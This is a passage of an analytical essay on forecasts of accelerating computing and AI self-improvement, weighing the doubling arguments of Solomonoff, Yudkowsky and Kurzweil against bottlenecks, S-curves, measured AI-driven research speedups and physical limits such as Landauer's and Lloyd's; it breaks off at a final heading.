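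Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would then cost $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year would bring the infinity about 11 years later. He did not take the infinity literally, because he thought equations in science that produce one have usually stopped being valid near that point, but he did expect growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. So far that had depended on radically new technologies, and for the ones nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore assumed premise 2, the continued doubling, and added feedback to it.

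The historical record also casts doubt on the second equation. Responding to a later version of the argument, Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Singularity* that doubling times had not changed over the previous half century in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He also doubted that doubling that number the next year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

### Four years to infinity

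The later version, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, needs only faster researchers, not more of them. In a message to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996, Yudkowsky took the doubling of computing power every two years and assumed that those were two years of the designers' own working time. On that assumption, computing power would become infinite four years after machines matched human computer researchers.

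The machines begin at human speed and need two years to design chips that run twice as fast. Running on those chips, they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The first n doublings take 4(1 − 2^−n) years.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. But a finite limit barely changes how long the rise takes. If chips can run the designers at no more than about a thousand times human speed, or ten doublings, the designers reach that limit a day and a half before the four years are up. If the limit is a million times human speed, or twenty doublings, they reach it two minutes before. Chalmers thinks human processing is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so he concludes that machines could far exceed human speed in a relatively short time.

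The argument assumes not only that growth has no ceiling but also, more strongly, that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Hanson had objected on the mailing list that making a mind smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter minds take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. But chip design is itself a task that can get harder. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, and the total is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every doubling takes two years, as before. If the work rises faster than that, growth is slower than exponential. Each doubling has been taking more research effort, so the argument depends a good deal on how fast that effort rises.

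Yudkowsky soon gave up the scenario as a forecast. In a reply to Hanson, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and agreed that nothing justified an endless eighteen-month doubling (Yudkowsky, 1998). He kept the more modest claim that the human record is no longer a guide to the speed of progress once machines can influence it.

Chalmers also distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and says that either could happen without the other. In 2010 he thought software was the main obstacle to human-level AI, so he did not use hardware trends to predict when either explosion would start.

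### The part of each cycle that cannot be hurried

Machines that design chips can speed up the design work but not the construction of factories. Suppose each two-year doubling cycle consists of a year and a half of design and half a year of building and equipping a factory. If each doubling in computing speed halves only the design time, successive doublings take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.88 years and 0.69 years. The doubling time approaches six months, so growth becomes ordinary exponential growth again, at four times the old rate.

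| Speed compared with human designers | Years with human designers | Years with machine designers | Years with machine designers and a fixed half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 8 times | 6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 16 times | 8 | 3.75 | 4.8 |
| About 1,000 times | 20 | Just under 4 | 8 |
| About 1 million times | 40 | Just under 4 | 13 |

The fixed half-year removes the infinity without assuming any physical limits. It also makes the timing depend on the height of the ceiling, because a millionfold gain now takes five years longer than a thousandfold one. But 13 years is still a third of the time human designers would need, so this objection may not be decisive for someone who only wants to know whether machines will become very fast.

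The example is one case of a general bottleneck argument. If a fraction p of a process runs k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. When nine-tenths of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes 5.3 times faster. When nine-tenths takes no time at all, the remaining tenth still takes as long as ever, so the whole goes ten times faster and no more. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the same reasoning to economies, where tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back growth.

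One answer is that building factories may not stay slow, since robots might do it faster. Another is that machines can improve without new factories. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, but a small share of these emerged only after a delay, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the same multiplication had come from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software, or acquires more existing chips, resembles this faster reaction because it doesn't have to wait for a factory to be built.

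Yudkowsky also describes the opposite case, in which each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. Faster chips would then accomplish so little that Intel would have no reason to pay for new factories, and Moore's Law would end partly for lack of customers.

### Intel's engineers and their computers

Chip engineers have long designed on computers, and Kurzweil counted this as a feedback that was already speeding up growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) tested the idea by imagining that Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. In both cases he guessed "not all that much happens". A doubling might take nineteen months with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen, because the engineers' progress did not depend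 mainly on computing power. He supposed that Intel spent much more on salaries and factories than on computers.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was an outsider's guess. A commenter objected that designers have to simulate a chip before they manufacture it, and nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and still spend only a tiny part of its income on them. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem.

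The result changes if the engineers are software running on the chips. Yudkowsky imagines giving them chips from six doublings ahead, along with sensors and robotic arms that are just as fast. Progress would then be 64 times faster in calendar time. If the technology stalled and the engineers needed ten years of their own time to find the next breakthrough, the outside world would wait about two months. Progress would seem to the engineers to continue at its usual pace, while everything outside, including the motion of the planets, would seem slower.

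The history of Moore's Law cannot show whether progress depends on calendar time or on researchers' working time. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the two have always risen together. Yudkowsky preferred working time because research causes the progress. That is reasonable for chip design, but less so for work that has to wait for factories and physical experiments.

### What AI has sped up so far

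Like the engineers in Yudkowsky's second case, AI systems that do research run on chips. So far, they have sped up software much more clearly than hardware.

Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had adopted the simpler version for a forthcoming AI chip. This is a direct example of a machine improving a chip's design, but one circuit is a small part of a chip. AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The routine therefore took up about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

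There is more evidence on AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did not work without them in any of the areas measured. The company derived these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

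These figures describe who does the design work in the loop, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and AI had made no difference to the rest, research would have gone only 1.35 times faster.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI research at Anthropic had accelerated, using eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no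 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This is the most direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. However, outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain. Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, finds a 90 per cent acceleration across the field in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

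In quick polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, a much larger gain than the company as a whole achieved. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If accurate, they would fit the bottleneck argument, since doing half the work 12 times as fast and the other half at the same speed makes the whole about 1.8 times as fast.

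Researchers disagree about how much faster research labour must go to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and disputes an estimate by Anthropic that implies about forty. The feedback would be far stronger if it is five, but the polls are too weak to show which figure is right.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. The measured feedback therefore comes from better software and methods, and it does not show whether AI shortens the doubling time of chips. Software can improve without waiting for new factories, but improving it still takes computing for training and experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing for either would stop progress within the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had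 changed several times during the study and it was not confident of this.

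## The objection that exponential growth cannot last on finite resources

All of these forecasts depend on computing continuing to double for decades. In *No Exponential is Forever*, his address to chip engineers in San Francisco in February 2003, Moore said that no physical quantity can change exponentially forever and that every such trend leads to some kind of catastrophe if projected far enough.

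Moore described one of these catastrophes in the questions after his talk, which Intel published in its *Keynote Transcript* (Moore, 2003). When he last plotted the chip industry's revenue against the output of the world economy, the two lines met in 2017. After that the industry would have been larger than the world economy, so he concluded that its growth had to slow down. The date is sensitive to the growth rates. Moore put the chip industry at about 1 per cent of the US economy and its average growth at 14 per cent a year. If the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, the industry would need 56 years to equal it, so his plot presumably assumed that the industry would grow faster.

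Moore was less sure when chips themselves would stop improving. He had once thought that printed lines could not get much narrower than 1 micrometre, and later that the limit was a quarter of a micrometre. By 2003 factories were producing features of 0.09 micrometres. He had also thought a million dollars was too much to pay for one machine, but by then the machines that print chips cost more than $10 million. He told the engineers that their job was "delaying forever", and he expected progress to slow gradually rather than stop abruptly.

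### The argument in steps

Put formally, the objection runs as follows:

1. Each unit of computing takes at least an amount r of some resource, such as silicon, energy or money.
2. The supply of that resource cannot exceed R.
3. Computing therefore cannot exceed K = R/r.
4. If computing starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, it reaches K after T × log₂(K/x₀) years.
5. That is a finite time, so the doubling has to slow down or stop by then.

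Steps 3 to 5 are arithmetic, and few people would dispute step 2. Step 1 is less obvious. A rabbit always needs about the same amount of grass, but engineers have kept lowering the amount of silicon and energy that a transistor needs. If r could halve with every doubling, a fixed supply would never run out. Anyone making the objection therefore has to explain why r cannot keep falling. For transistors, one reason is that nobody can build a switch out of less than one atom.

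### What might run out

Critics disagree about which limit matters, and each limit counts against a different part of premise 2, the claim that computing will keep doubling at roughly the same pace.

The most general limit comes from physics. A given amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing, whatever the design of the machine, so computing power cannot keep doubling forever on finite resources. But premise 2 only has to hold until computers surpass the brain by some margin, so this limit threatens the forecasts only if computers would reach it before then.

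The limit on a single technology is lower than the limit on computing as a whole, and growth reaches it sooner. *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book on the blog Crooked Timber, reported that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. The industry's plans covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a 100-fold gain in computing power. The 15-year estimate is too pessimistic. If density doubles every two years, 90-nanometre features shrink about 13-fold in 15 years, to roughly 7 nanometres, which is still some thirty times the width of a silicon atom. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) puts the transistors in the best circuits at only ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and adds that a circuit overheats if too much energy flows through it. Such limits undermine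 the inference from chips' past growth to their future growth, but they do not refute premise 2 if another technology can take over.

Other critics expect a shortage of money, energy or researchers. Thorstad notes that new chip factories cost billions of dollars and that companies find it increasingly hard to meet their targets by spending more. Such a shortage need not stop the doubling, but it makes each doubling slower or more expensive, which counts against the part of premise 2 about pace.

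The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* extends the objection from chips to AI. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI to bacteria that multiply until they reach the edge of the petri dish. The author argues that more computing helps only if there is more data to train on, and that new knowledge has to come from experiments that take time. This argument disputes premise 3, that enough computing yields human-level AI, and would still apply if chips improved forever.

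### Why a much higher ceiling adds only a few years

Pointing out how much matter and energy there is does not fully answer the critics, because when a quantity doubles regularly, raising its limit by some factor adds only the time the quantity takes to grow by that factor.

| Ceiling higher by a factor of | Extra doublings | Extra years at two years each | Extra years at one year each |
|---|---|---|---|
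| 10 | 3.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 trillion trillion | 80 | 160 | 80 |

Kurzweil tells the old story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Half the board takes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The whole board takes 18 million trillion grains, and growing them at ten grains per square inch would take fields covering twice the Earth's surface, oceans included. With a thousand Earths, the emperor could have filled ten more squares than with one. Kurzweil uses the story to explain why exponential growth seems to come from nowhere. In 2001 he counted slightly more than 32 doublings in the performance of computers since the Second World War, which put them at the start of the second half of the board.

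By the same arithmetic, a critic who shows that the ceiling is a thousand times lower than a forecaster believed brings the predicted end of growth forward by only twenty years. Moravec's forecast of a home computer that matches the brain needed nearly twenty doublings of the computing power that $1,000 bought in 1997, so only a ceiling below about a million times that power would rule it out.

### Modis and the S-curve

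The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis claims in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that all natural growth follows S-curves, so it is never exponential for long. For example, when a new product sells by word of mouth, sales speed up as each buyer brings in others, then slow as fewer people are left to buy it.

By the time an S-curve visibly separates from an exponential, the ceiling is near. The S-curve is about 1 per cent below the exponential when the exponential reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, 9 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent, and 50 per cent below when it reaches the ceiling itself. At one doubling every two years, the exponential takes less than seven years to grow from 10 per cent of the ceiling to the ceiling. An observer whose data scatter by 10 per cent would therefore have about seven years' warning.

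It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off this century. Another, fitted to the two thousand years up to 2000, rises until 2700 towards a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. Even that range may be too narrow, because he also says that population had reached 23 per cent of the ceiling, which would make the ceiling about 26 billion.

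Modis based his ceiling for Moore's Law on Moore's expectation of three more generations, not on the data. He reasoned that a gradual slowdown would keep the total gain below eightfold, and he forced his S-curve to level off by the late 2020s. On the fifty-year trend, a processor of 2012 had around 2.7 billion transistors, so an eightfold gain would end near 22 billion. But Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. Modis may still be right about the shape of the curve, but his ceiling was at least five times too low.

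Modis's case against the Singularity also relies on a claim about the "knee", Kurzweil's term for the point where an exponential trend starts to transform society. Modis argues that a process cannot have a serious impact until it has completed at least a tenth of its growth, just as a seedling at a tenth of a tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. He places the knee at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling for US oil production, world population and Moore's Law. That would leave at most a 14-fold increase after the knee, which he considers too little for a Singularity. But he assumed the ceiling for Moore's Law, and he admits that the position of a knee is subjective. The logistic equation also doesn't rule out a technology changing society at a millionth of its ceiling.

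Modis has a better answer to Kurzweil's argument that new technologies will succeed old ones. He says that small S-curves can follow one another, but together they trace a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, Italy built its railways in three waves, and both totals followed one large S-curve. According to Modis, the small curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling, so ever shorter product generations may be a sign of exhaustion. Kurzweil reads them as acceleration. Short generations fit both readings, because in Modis's own table they are equally short at 13 per cent of the large curve's ceiling and at 87 per cent. To tell the readings apart, one has to know whether the generations used to be longer or have been short from the start.

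### The population forecast for 2026

A forecast of world population shows how a trend can fit the past closely and then fail. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on 13 November 2026.

They knew about S-curves. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth per fly falls as the bottle fills. But people can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean better technology and better living conditions, so that growth per person rises with the size of the population. The authors assumed

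dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the population and a and k are constants, and fitted the solution to 24 estimates of past populations. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent is close to 1, so this is almost exactly a hyperbola. The formula differed from the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average.

The predicted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster and his co-authors also worked out how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the data of their time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, so the forecast seemed to become more reliable with time.

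| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| November 2025 | 179 billion | About 8 billion |

The formula held up for more than three decades. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of its prediction in 1994, but that the data up to 2010 no longer supported the model. Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that the growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the forecast appeared, though nobody knew it at the time. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the latest United Nations projection shows population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining.

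This example is strong evidence against relying on a good fit. Two thousand years of data, far more than exist for any kind of computer, did not show that the trend was about to end. The example is weaker evidence for the finite-resources objection, because food and space did not run out. Instead, death rates fell, more children survived, and families chose to have fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Modis adds that as living standards rose, people had things they would rather do than raise more children. Growth in computing could end similarly if customers no longer want to pay for more of it, long before atoms or energy run short.

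Von Foerster and his coauthors may not have expected population to become infinite either. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they said society would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate is now slightly below that. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold population down.

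### How much evidence sustained growth needs

Thorstad cites the population forecast to argue that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that machines which improve themselves will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He considers sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth an extraordinary claim, because many quantities grow fast for a time and then level off. Its advocates therefore need many excellent reasons to expect such growth, beyond showing that it is physically possible or that the evidence does not rule it out. Until they provide those reasons, Thorstad thinks people should give the claim a very low probability.

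The size of the burden depends on the growth in question. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes 20. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad criticises, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, finds a similar result absurd. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the fifteenth comes about 27 years from now and takes roughly eight hours.

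By Thorstad's standard, such accelerating growth needs more evidence than Moore's Law does. Transistor counts have doubled about every two years for half a century, so a forecast of a few more doublings at that pace is not extraordinary. A forecast of forty more would be, because transistor counts would have to grow another trillionfold when engineers already build transistors at close to the scale of atoms. People who name a date for the end of the trend also need evidence, and many of them have been wrong so far.

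Thorstad also distinguishes local from global evidence. Fast progress at one moment, particularly early in a field when easy discoveries remain, does not show that progress will stay fast. The same caution applies to the measured acceleration of AI research in 2026, which covers only about a year.

### Kurzweil's reply

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil called the objection the "criticism from Malthus", after the economist who argued that population would outgrow its food supply. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints his summary, which is that exponential trends inevitably run out of the resources that sustain them and that there will not be enough energy. Kurzweil had already replied to the objection in his 2001 essay.

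Kurzweil accepts that the objection holds for animals. When rabbits arrived in Australia, their numbers grew exponentially until food and space ran short. But he regards technology as an evolutionary process, like the evolution of life, and says that such a process depends on two resources that are "relatively unbounded":

- **The order that the process has already built up.** Each stage supplies better tools for the next. DNA made evolution faster, and computer-aided design speeds up the development of the next computers.
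- **The "chaos" of the environment.** Mutations and changing conditions give life new options to try. In technology, human ingenuity and shifting markets do the same.

He concedes that Moore's Law will end, and also that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of intelligence, which he calls "a valid issue". According to his models, computing will not approach that limit in this century, but the limit will become a problem within a couple of centuries.

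The distinction between rabbits and technology resembles the one von Foerster and his co-authors drew between fruit flies and people. In both arguments, growth creates new means of growing, so the usual ceiling does not apply. That was a reasonable account of population until about 1960. But it did not explain why people would keep using their growing abilities to have more children, and Kurzweil's version also depends on people continuing to use better tools to build cheaper computers.

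Kurzweil's reply does answer the objection that a single technology has a ceiling, since he accepts the ceiling and expects another technology to take over. The strength of his answer depends on whether past successions are a guide to the next one. Moore doubted that they are. In 2003 he said that companies had spent well over $100 billion on semiconductor research, and that a rival technology would have to match the result more or less in one step. He remembered how hard it had been for chips to replace magnetic memory, even though they eventually did.

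Kurzweil's only answer to the physical limits on computing is that they lie beyond this century. He acknowledges that order and chaos cannot get round these limits, so his answer depends on how far away they are. His own curve approaches them quickly. It gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100, or 10^49 times as much as in 2000. Steady doubling every two years would take about 325 years to produce the same increase. The curve also far exceeds his written prediction that machine intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence at the end of the century. On the curve, $1,000 would buy 10^32 times the computing power of ten billion brains. His claim about the limits is easier to believe if growth falls well short of his curve.

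The reply is weakest against a shortage of inputs. Ingenuity and better tools do not pay for factories or generate electricity, although they can reduce the need for both. Kurzweil's model assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially, and Moore's plot of revenue against world output shows why that cannot last unless the whole economy grows as fast. The reply is stronger against a shortage of researchers than against a shortage of money or energy, because if machines can do research, the supply of researchers grows with the supply of computing, as in Solomonoff's model.

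### Whether anyone has defended endless growth

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, accuses people who expect the Singularity of extrapolating Moore's Law "indefinitely into the future". This is not true of Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to last until 2019 and all growth in computing to last a couple of centuries. Solomonoff, Chalmers and Yudkowsky did not predict endless growth either. Nordmann is more convincing when he complains that such forecasters take the next technology for granted while the chip industry worries about whether it will work.

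*Moore's Law*, an essay on the website Edge, comes closer to defending endless growth. It says that "the digital is not a finite resource" and that digital progress will not slow down when one of its strands ends. But the essay is about the spread of digital technology through science, politics and society, which it says is impossible to measure. It predicts that transistors will stop shrinking at around 5 nanometres and argues that people should give up Moore's Law as a picture of progress.

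The objection therefore refutes a claim that these forecasters did not make. It does show that their formulas cannot be literally true near the date when they reach infinity, and that anyone who extrapolates a trend must say where it ends. But it cannot show that growth will stop before machines match or surpass people. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* concedes this, since a limit that takes effect only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to matter. The post predicts that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything humanity knows. A commenter agrees that growth will follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above the human level, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal.

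## How far computing is from its physical limits

Physicists and engineers have calculated several of the limits that Kurzweil said computing would not reach this century. Their results differ by hundreds of doublings because the calculations make different assumptions about what people can build.

A 2025 chip performs about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note. The chip-design company Velaura AI (2026) gives 1,000 watts, or 1,000 joules a second, as the typical power of an AI chip. Such a chip therefore performs about 10^16 operations per second. The table counts doublings from that rate and assumes that the chip and its package weigh a kilogram.

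| Limit | What it restricts | Doublings left | Years at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy within reach in an accelerating universe | All the computing anyone can ever do | About 320 | 640 |
| All mass turned into energy | Speed of one kilogram | 115 | 230 |
| One bit on every atom | Speed of one kilogram of ordinary matter | 80 | 160 |
| Heat from erasing bits | Operations per joule, unless the computer avoids erasing | 21.5 | 43 |
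| Conventional silicon | Operations per joule | 9 | 18 |

### The energy in an accelerating universe

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that this restricts all the computing that any civilisation can ever do. They assume that the cause is vacuum energy, a constant density of energy in empty space. Space then expands exponentially at a fixed rate H, and everything farther away than c/H, where c is the speed of light, recedes faster than light and stays out of reach for good. Their calculation has three steps:

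1. A civilisation sends out machines that copy themselves, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Radiation can get back only from within half the distance c/H, which is an eighth of the volume, and the expansion weakens it on the way by another factor of eight on average. The most energy that can arrive is E = Ωc⁵/(128GH), where Ω is matter's share of the energy in the universe and G is the gravitational constant. This is about 3.5×10^67 joules.
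2. In such a universe, every observer receives a faint radiation with the temperature T = ħH/(2πk), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is the Boltzmann constant. That is about 3×10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, and no computer can stay colder without spending energy.
3. Processing one bit at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2. Dividing the energy by this cost gives 1.35×10^120 bits.

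Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's Law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show how they got this figure, but the bound of 1.35×10^120 bits is 399 doublings from a single bit, which would take 599 years at 18 months each. A real chip already processes far more than one bit, so it would need fewer doublings. If the 2025 chip's speed kept doubling, its running total would reach the bound after about 320 doublings, which would take 480 years at 18 months each or 640 years at two years each.

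The third step is the most doubtful, because a computer must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy only for each bit it erases. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman called almost heat-free computing the only remaining hope for endless life in such a universe. They rejected it because a mind with finite memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the physicist Freeman Dyson answered that life could still last forever if the computers were analogue instead of digital.

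For the forecasts, this dispute hardly matters, because Moravec's needed fewer than twenty doublings.

### A kilogram of matter

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a single computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

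2E / (πħ)

operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not help, because each one gets less energy and runs more slowly in proportion. Lloyd assumed that the whole mass is available as energy, so E = mc² = 9×10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4×10^50 operations per second.

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review estimated the gap between current speeds and the theoretical limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, takes 3.32 doublings, so closing the gap would take about 116 doublings, or some 230 years at two years per doubling. Starting from the 2025 chip gives almost the same number. In 2000 Lloyd estimated the gap at forty orders of magnitude and the time to close it under Moore's Law at 250 years, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

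Most of this room for improvement is probably unusable. To run at the limit, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would release 4×10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre machine.

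Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter, which holds about 10^25 atomic nuclei, could compute. If each nucleus stored one bit and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, each bit could change 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. That is 80 doublings above the 2025 chip, so the other 35 depend on converting mass into energy. Even this computer would need to waste almost no energy, because if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 160 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

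The comparison also equates one bit flip with one arithmetic operation. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that an operation on four-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors even on an efficient chip, which removes another 5 to 12 doublings.

Kurzweil's fitted curve reaches these limits this century, sooner than he said. On that curve, $1,000 buys 10^40 calculations per second in 2075 and 5.4×10^50 in 2090. If a $1,000 computer weighs a kilogram, it passes the limit for ordinary matter in 2075 and the limit for any matter in 2090.

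Memory has a separate limit. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. He assumed that the second law of thermodynamics also holds for black holes. If a region held more information than this, someone could drop it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the bound is 1.6×10^42 bits.

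Bekenstein's formula is too general to describe any particular machine closely. Lloyd assumed that radiation fills the litre and got 2×10^31 bits. Compressing the computer speeds up communication between its parts but reduces its memory. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would hold only 4×10^16 bits, or about five million gigabytes. A terabyte of memory would have to double 40 times to reach one bit per atomic nucleus, 61 times to reach Lloyd's estimate and 97 times to reach the Bekenstein bound. Lloyd thought that engineers might approach the limits on memory more easily than the limits on speed, because quantum computers already stored bits on single atoms. But engineers would also need a way to get the data in and out. At a trillion bits per second, reading 10^23 bits one after another would take thousands of years.

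### Landauer's limit

The nearest general limit is on energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasing a bit leaves it at 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary logic also erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the three other pairs of inputs.

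At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9×10^−21 joules. Forethought reasons that an operation that takes in two eight-bit numbers and outputs one loses eight bits, and it adds two more for the intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, one joule is enough for about 3×10^19 operations, which is three million times what a 2025 chip achieves, or 21.5 doublings.

The gap is somewhat smaller for a single switch. Physics World reports that the energy per switch has fallen about a millionfold, from nanojoules in an old discrete transistor to femtojoules in a modern chip. One femtojoule is still about 350,000 times Landauer's limit, or 18 doublings above it. On a logarithmic scale, the industry has therefore covered more than half the distance from the old transistor to the limit.

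Landauer's limit does not rule out Kurzweil's forecast of a $1,000 computer that matches one brain. The 2×10^16 calculations per second he assumes need 2,000 watts on a 2025 chip and would need less than a thousandth of a watt at the limit. But the $1,000 computer he forecasts for 2049 would match ten billion brains and draw about 7 megawatts even at the limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost more than the machine after an hour and a half. Such a computer would be practical only if it avoided most erasure or electricity became far cheaper.

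### Experiments near the limit

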